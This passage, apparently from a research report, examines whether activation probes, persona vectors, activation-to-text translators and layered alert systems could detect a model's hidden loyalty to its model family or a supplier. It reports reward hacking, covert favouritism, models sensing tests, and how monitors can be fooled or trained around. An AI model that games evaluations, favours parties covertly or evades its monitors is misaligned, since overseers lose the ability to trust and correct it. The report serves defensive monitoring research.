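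The evidence for different premises also comes from different models and groups, so together it doesn't make a case against any one model. Even if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be only about 26% (0.8⁶). On current evidence, the second and fifth deserve much lower probabilities than that 80%.

Even if a model's use of "we" is only weak evidence of loyalty, the model could still be loyal, since a model could be loyal to a company that it always calls "they".

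Hao and Ho plan to release their trained models, which would let researchers test most of these premises on the same system. Researchers could put the family version of Gemma and the original Gemma into the resource-sharing task, label their peers as Gemma or Qwen, and gradually increase how much the models give up by helping. If only the family version favoured peers labelled as Gemma, and kept doing so as it had to give up more, its self-conception would have led it to favour its group at its own expense. The researchers could then tell the model in the prompt that it is Qwen. If it is loyal to the Gemma family, it should keep helping Gemmas.

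## Whether a monitor could read loyalty from these representations

Experiments like this one show what a model does while researchers are testing it. A company that relies on a model would also want a monitor, a system that watches the model's outputs or activations while it is in use and raises an alert. Developers already run monitors for misuse and for agents that exceed their instructions, but none appears to have published one for loyalty.

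### Three readings and the labels they need

Suppose a bakery uses a model to choose suppliers, and the model writes, "We should renew the contract with Northwind Flour." A monitor could try to read three things from the activations that produced that sentence.

| What the monitor reads | In this sentence | What the training labels have to record |
|---|---|---|
| The referent of "we" | The bakery | Whom the word covers in each text |
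| The model's own place in a group | Probably none, since it is writing for a customer | What each model takes itself to be when nobody has given it a role |
| A disposition to favour a party | Unknown, but possibly Northwind | Which party each model favours, and how much it gives up to do so |

Labels for what "we" refers to can't replace labels for loyalty. Suppose one version of the bakery's model is impartial, and another recommends Northwind even when a rival sells equally good flour for 10% less. Both versions write a thousand reports and always use "we" to mean the bakery. The referent labels are the same for both, so they provide no training signal for a probe to distinguish the two versions. A probe trained on whether "we" includes the reader would have the same problem.

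Researchers have to label each model, rather than each sentence, by whether the model sees itself as part of a group, because a model can write "we Gemmas" as a role or a stock phrase. This requires models whose self-conception is already known. Even then, the labels would not establish loyalty, because a model could count itself among the bakery's staff and still favour Northwind.

Labels for favouritism have to come from choices. Researchers could offer the model the same two suppliers repeatedly, raise Northwind's price a little each time, and note when the model switches. They should then swap the names, in case the model just prefers whichever supplier is listed first. If it stays with Northwind until Northwind costs 12% more, but leaves the rival once the rival costs 2% more, the 10-point difference measures how much it favours Northwind. They would attach this label to the activations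 recorded before each choice. Each label takes dozens of trials, whereas a person can often label a "we" in seconds.

### Tracking character traits

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method for tracking traits such as sycophancy, and it is probably the closest existing model for a loyalty monitor. An automated system takes a description of a trait and writes prompts that bring it out and prompts that do the opposite. The researchers average the activations h over each kind of reply and subtract:

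v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

A natural reading for new activations is how far they point along v:

s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

If v is (3, 4), its length ‖v‖ is 5. Activations of (2, 1) then give a reading of (6 + 4)/5 = 2, and activations of (1, −2) give (3 − 8)/5 = −1.

The researchers tested this on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the sycophancy vector to a model's activations made the model flatter the user, so the vector passed a causal test. They then wrote system prompts that encouraged a trait to different degrees. When a reply was going to show the trait, the vector was active before the reply began. A loyalty monitor would need to give the same kind of early warning to stop a bad purchase.

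In principle the method works for any trait that someone can describe, so researchers could try it on "recommends Northwind even when another supplier is better". But the prompts would produce this behaviour by asking for it, so the resulting vector might represent obeying an instruction or playing a Northwind salesman. Loyalty that the model shows without being asked could be represented differently.

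One result suggests that the vectors capture more than instructions. The researchers ranked a large set of real chats by how strongly training on them should push a model along each vector. Models trained on the chats ranked highest for sycophancy became more sycophantic than models trained on random chats. This held even after another model filtered out chats that were openly sycophantic. A developer could use a similar ranking to check whether training data would teach a model to favour a company, which may be easier than detecting the favouritism after training.

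### Probes for hidden behaviour

Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that questioning a model rarely revealed a narrow loyalty planted in it. That makes it more important to know whether probes of a model's internal representations can detect hidden behaviour.

In an encouraging early result, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple linear probes could detect "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a certain cue appeared. Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether such probes would also work on deceptive models that have gone through adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that trigger bad behaviour and train the model not to produce it. Planted behaviour may also be easier to detect than behaviour that a model picks up by accident.

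Goodfire's later *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studied reward hacking that nobody had planted. A model that reward hacks gets a good score without doing the task, for instance by copying a remembered solution when told to work it out. Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max did this in 50 to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. The researchers compared average activations on simple, artificial code examples and found a direction that accompanies the behaviour.

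To check what the direction represented, Goodfire looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to be fast in speed tests but not in ordinary use. Probes for reward hacking caught cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning missed, and they generalized well beyond their training data. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

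A direction found with toy examples also appeared in long agent tasks, which is a good sign for a loyalty monitor. But reward hacking was so common in these tests that there were plenty of real cases to check against, and most alerts would have been correct even with a mediocre probe. Loyalty may be very rare, so a monitor for it could have few real cases to check against and raise mostly false alerts.

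The signal was also associated with concepts such as cheating and avoiding detection. A purchasing model that hides its preference for Northwind might activate the same concepts, but one that has come to treat Northwind as the best supplier might not, because it would have nothing to hide.

Goodfire describes the attack on Hugging Face as reward hacking, because the OpenAI agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. A probe for reward hacking might have raised an alert in time, but it would not have shown whether the agents were helping each other out of loyalty.

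Monitoring a model's individual neurons might avoid the need for labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Harmful text is also easier to detect than loyalty, because a reader can often recognise harm from the text alone.

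### Audits and translations into text

An audit examines a model as a whole, ideally before release, and doesn't have to judge each conversation. In 2025, several teams competed to find a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* reports that the team with only ordinary API access failed. Another team, which could see the training data and write the start of the model's replies, succeeded by starting a reply as if it were the model's private notes. In a follow-up comparison of eight techniques, searching the training data and examining sparse autoencoder features worked best. A developer is therefore much better placed than a customer to find a loyalty.

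Since then, researchers have trained models to translate activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the idea. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success as

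FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation. FVE is the fraction of variance explained. It would be 0 if the second copy always guessed the average, and 1 if it made no errors. The systems in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation never made it into the text. A preference that matters only occasionally could easily be in the missing part.

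Anthropic tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor using these translations identified the motivation 12 to 15% of the time, without seeing the training data. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. The translations helped, but the auditor still failed most of the time, and a model that favours one flour supplier would be harder to catch because it leaves fewer clues.

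The translations also suggested that Claude often suspects it is being tested without saying so. They showed signs of this suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding behaviour and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real chats. Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the translations by rewriting the tests to look more realistic, which should make Claude less suspicious. Signs of suspicion did become less common.

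Researchers could check a loyalty reading in a similar way. The reading should rise when they tell the model that an unnamed supplier is Northwind, and fall when they replace that name with another supplier's.

The main weakness of the translations is that they invent details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, one might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several neighbouring tokens. That is accurate enough for an auditor looking for ideas, but a loyalty monitor also has to identify whom the model is loyal to. If a translation correctly reported a preference for one supplier but got the name wrong, the auditor would investigate the wrong company.

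*LatentQA* trains a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. An auditor could ask "Whom does 'we' include here?" or "Which supplier does this model favour?" Training the model requires example questions with answers that are at least roughly right. Such answers are easy to produce for the first question but very hard to produce for the second.

A simpler tool reads out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved version with preliminary results in *Circuits Updates*. The tool might show "Northwind" while the model compares prices, but that would be expected because Northwind is on the list.

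One could also ask the model about its loyalties, but a sincere model could still fail to report a preference that affects its choices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), the best models noticed and correctly named a concept injected into their activations only about 20% of the time.

### What developers run now

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team sees a growing need to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations directly, and considers them urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

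OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes on activations, then uses a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people.

Some monitors don't interpret activations. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation for misuse right after it replies. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method is much less suited to detecting disloyalty than misuse by users, because a disloyal model would be assessing itself.

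According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood, and some of the most useful techniques could get worse as AI develops.

### Why most alerts would be false

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms when disloyalty is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is disloyal, and a monitor catches 95% of the disloyal conversations but also flags 1% of ordinary ones. The table shows the expected results for a million conversations.

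| | Disloyal | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alerts | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or 0.94%. Someone would have to read about 106 alerts to find one disloyal conversation. Catching every disloyal conversation would raise the share of real alerts only to 0.99%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500.

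The same result follows from multiplying odds:

odds after an alert = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate) = (1 / 9,999) × (0.95 / 0.01) ≈ 0.0095

Odds make it easy to see why OpenAI uses layers of checks. If a second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it multiplies the odds that an alert is real by 95 again, to about 0.90, so 47% of the remaining alerts are real. A third such check raises that share to nearly 99%, but the three checks together miss about 14% of disloyal conversations.

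In practice, different checks are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A user's novel about a loyal spy could mislead both a probe and a model that reviews the text. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the first check's false alarms instead of 1%, about 90 real alerts and 2,000 false ones would remain, so only about 4% of alerts would be real. Combining checks helps most when they use different evidence, such as activations, then the text, then the model's behaviour on a similar task with the names changed.

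Loyalty is easier to detect than misuse in one respect, because it is a disposition of the model, so a monitor can combine evidence from many conversations. At the same false-alarm rate, a million conversations would produce about 10,000 alerts with an impartial model and 10,094 with the disloyal model above. Chance moves these totals by about 100, so this difference wouldn't reliably distinguish the two models. In 100 million conversations, the gap would be about 9,400 alerts, while chance would move the totals by only about 1,000.

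That would be convincing if the developer knew the impartial model's alert rate almost exactly, because the comparison is between 1.0000% and 1.0094%. An election or a new trend in role-play could change the rate by far more than 0.0094 percentage points. Giving both models the same conversations would remove this source of error, but not differences in how the monitor works on each model.

### False alarms from ordinary text

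Stock phrases can mislead a monitor trained on "we". If a model writes that "our ancestors" craved sugar, the monitor might report that the model counts itself as human and favours humans. Such phrases are mostly a convention of human writing. The best remedy is to train the monitor on negative examples that contain these phrases, taken from models that showed no favouritism in their choices. The monitor then can't get the label right by recognising the phrase.

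An existing list of labelled features would not solve this problem, because its labels can be no more specific than the data they come from. Jørgensen and Hansen, for instance, labelled features with the tags that people add to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Those tags include "baseball", but probably don't include one for favouring one's own model family.

Role-play and quotation produce much stronger wording. Asked for a guard's oath for a user's film script, the model might write, "We serve the Emperor and no one else." Anthropic similarly found that some requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector. A monitor could compare its reading during the oath with its reading when the model next makes a decision for the user, such as which editing software to recommend. If the loyalty belongs only to the guard, it should not appear in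 the second reading.

Ignoring role-play altogether would be a mistake, though. An agent with a SOUL.md instruction to put one company first is also playing a role, and its choices affect real customers. The role-play chats were also among the data ranked as likely to make a model more sycophantic, so they were not simply false alarms.

Language can cause errors in both directions. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model represented Russian internally well before it wrote any. The translated activations suggested that the model had guessed, from weak clues, that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. A crude monitor might wrongly classify the model's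 early representations of Russian as an attachment to Russia.

A probe trained on English might also miss the same favouritism in Indonesian. Features related to stereotypes seldom had similar effects across languages, and the same may be true of features related to loyalty. Setting the alert threshold separately for each language, using ordinary conversations in that language, would reduce the false alarms but would not recover the missed cases. To find those, researchers have to present the same choice between Northwind and its rival in each language and check whether the monitor still detects the preference.

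### Loyalties that a monitor would miss

The bakery's model can favour Northwind while always calling it "they", as in "They deliver on time." A monitor that only examines the activations at "we" would miss this. It should instead examine the activations after the model has seen all the offers but before it recommends one. Pronouns would then be useful only as a source of test cases. This approach covers models that are loyal to a group they don't belong to, but it requires many more checks, each of which could raise a false alarm.

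Training can also change a model's words without changing its choices. Suppose a developer notices a model writing "we Gemmas" and trains it to write "Gemma models" instead. The model may still give other Gemmas more than their share of resources, but a monitor that relied on the old wording would no longer raise alerts. Shone and Dunlap found a similar problem in "unlearning", training that aims to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

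After training, the developer should therefore repeat the tests in which the model can give something up to benefit Gemmas. If the alerts have stopped but the model still gives up as much as before, the training has broken the monitor without fixing the problem. It would also be wise to keep at least one monitor out of training entirely, because a model rewarded for low readings may learn to produce them without becoming less loyal.

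Models already have some control over the representations a monitor would read. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Their activations represented the word more strongly when they were told to think about it. Offering a reward for thinking about the word, instead of instructing them to, had similar effects. But even models told not to think about the word represented it more strongly than usual, so their control is far from complete.

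### A test with known cases

A fair test could start with the trained models from *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, because researchers already know their self-conceptions. All 30 models, including those with a sixth self-conception called "Agent", went through the same kind of training. A monitor that only detected extra training would flag all of them, so the versions with other self-conceptions are a useful control.

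We know these models' identity, but not whether they are loyal. In one scenario, a model had to choose which three of its five attributes to carry over to a new deployment. One attribute was an archive of earlier models in its series, which the family versions kept 71 percentage points more often than the original models did. Keeping the archive meant giving up another attribute, but the choice was hypothetical and did not make the operator's work any worse.

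The monitor's labels could come from the resource-sharing task, with peers presented as Gemma or Qwen and the model losing points on its own job when it helps them. For each version of Gemma, researchers would find the largest loss in score at which it still helps each kind of peer at least half the time, then subtract the figure for Qwen peers from the figure for Gemma peers. They would train the monitor on activations from before the model decides whether to help, and test it on models, groups, tasks and languages that were not used in training.

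The table gives invented results for four versions.

| Version of Gemma | Gives up for a Gemma | Gives up for a Qwen | Difference | Should the monitor raise an alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 5% | 0 | No |
| Family, first training run | 20% | 5% | 15 | Yes |
| Family, second training run | 5% | 5% | 0 | No |
| Goal | 20% | 20% | 0 | No |

The second family version is the most important case. It identifies with the Gemma family but does not favour it, so a monitor that flags it is detecting self-conception rather than loyalty. An alert on the goal version would suggest that the monitor is detecting generosity. To test causation, the researchers could remove the direction the monitor uses from the first family version. If that direction drives the favouritism, the 15-point difference should shrink while the help for Qwen stays at 5%.

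Testing the monitor on other groups requires training more models, because the family versions of Gemma identify with only one group. Researchers could use the same sort of dialogues to train some versions to identify with all open models, for example, or with all the agents in one company, and leave some of these groups out of the monitor's training. These versions should share one base model, because a direction found in Gemma's activations has no particular meaning in DeepSeek's. Each base model therefore needs its own monitor. To test the monitor across languages, researchers could train it on English and Spanish conversations and test it on Indonesian and Tamil ones.

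The test must include many ordinary conversations. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n conversations is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is about 5% when f ≈ 3/n. In the experiment on injected concepts, models reported no injected concepts in 100 trials without an injection, but a true false-alarm rate of almost 3% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. By the same standard, showing that a loyalty monitor's rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 ordinary conversations without a false alarm.

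The activation monitor should be compared with a monitor that reads only text. The text monitor should get the full transcript, including any written reasoning, with the same labels and the same false-alarm limit. The activation monitor is worth the extra resources only if it catches cases that the text monitor misses, or catches them before the model acts. Neither monitor should use answers to direct questions about what the models are, since Hao and Ho trained the models to answer those openly. The researchers should also run the test both with and without written reasoning. An activation monitor that does better only when there is no written reasoning could still be valuable, given Lindsey's concern about how much newer models leave unwritten.

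Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so even ten thousand conversations with one version provide only one example of a trained self-conception. A probe could score well by learning a quirk of that training run. To rule this out, researchers would need to train each version several times and test the monitor on whole runs excluded from its training data.
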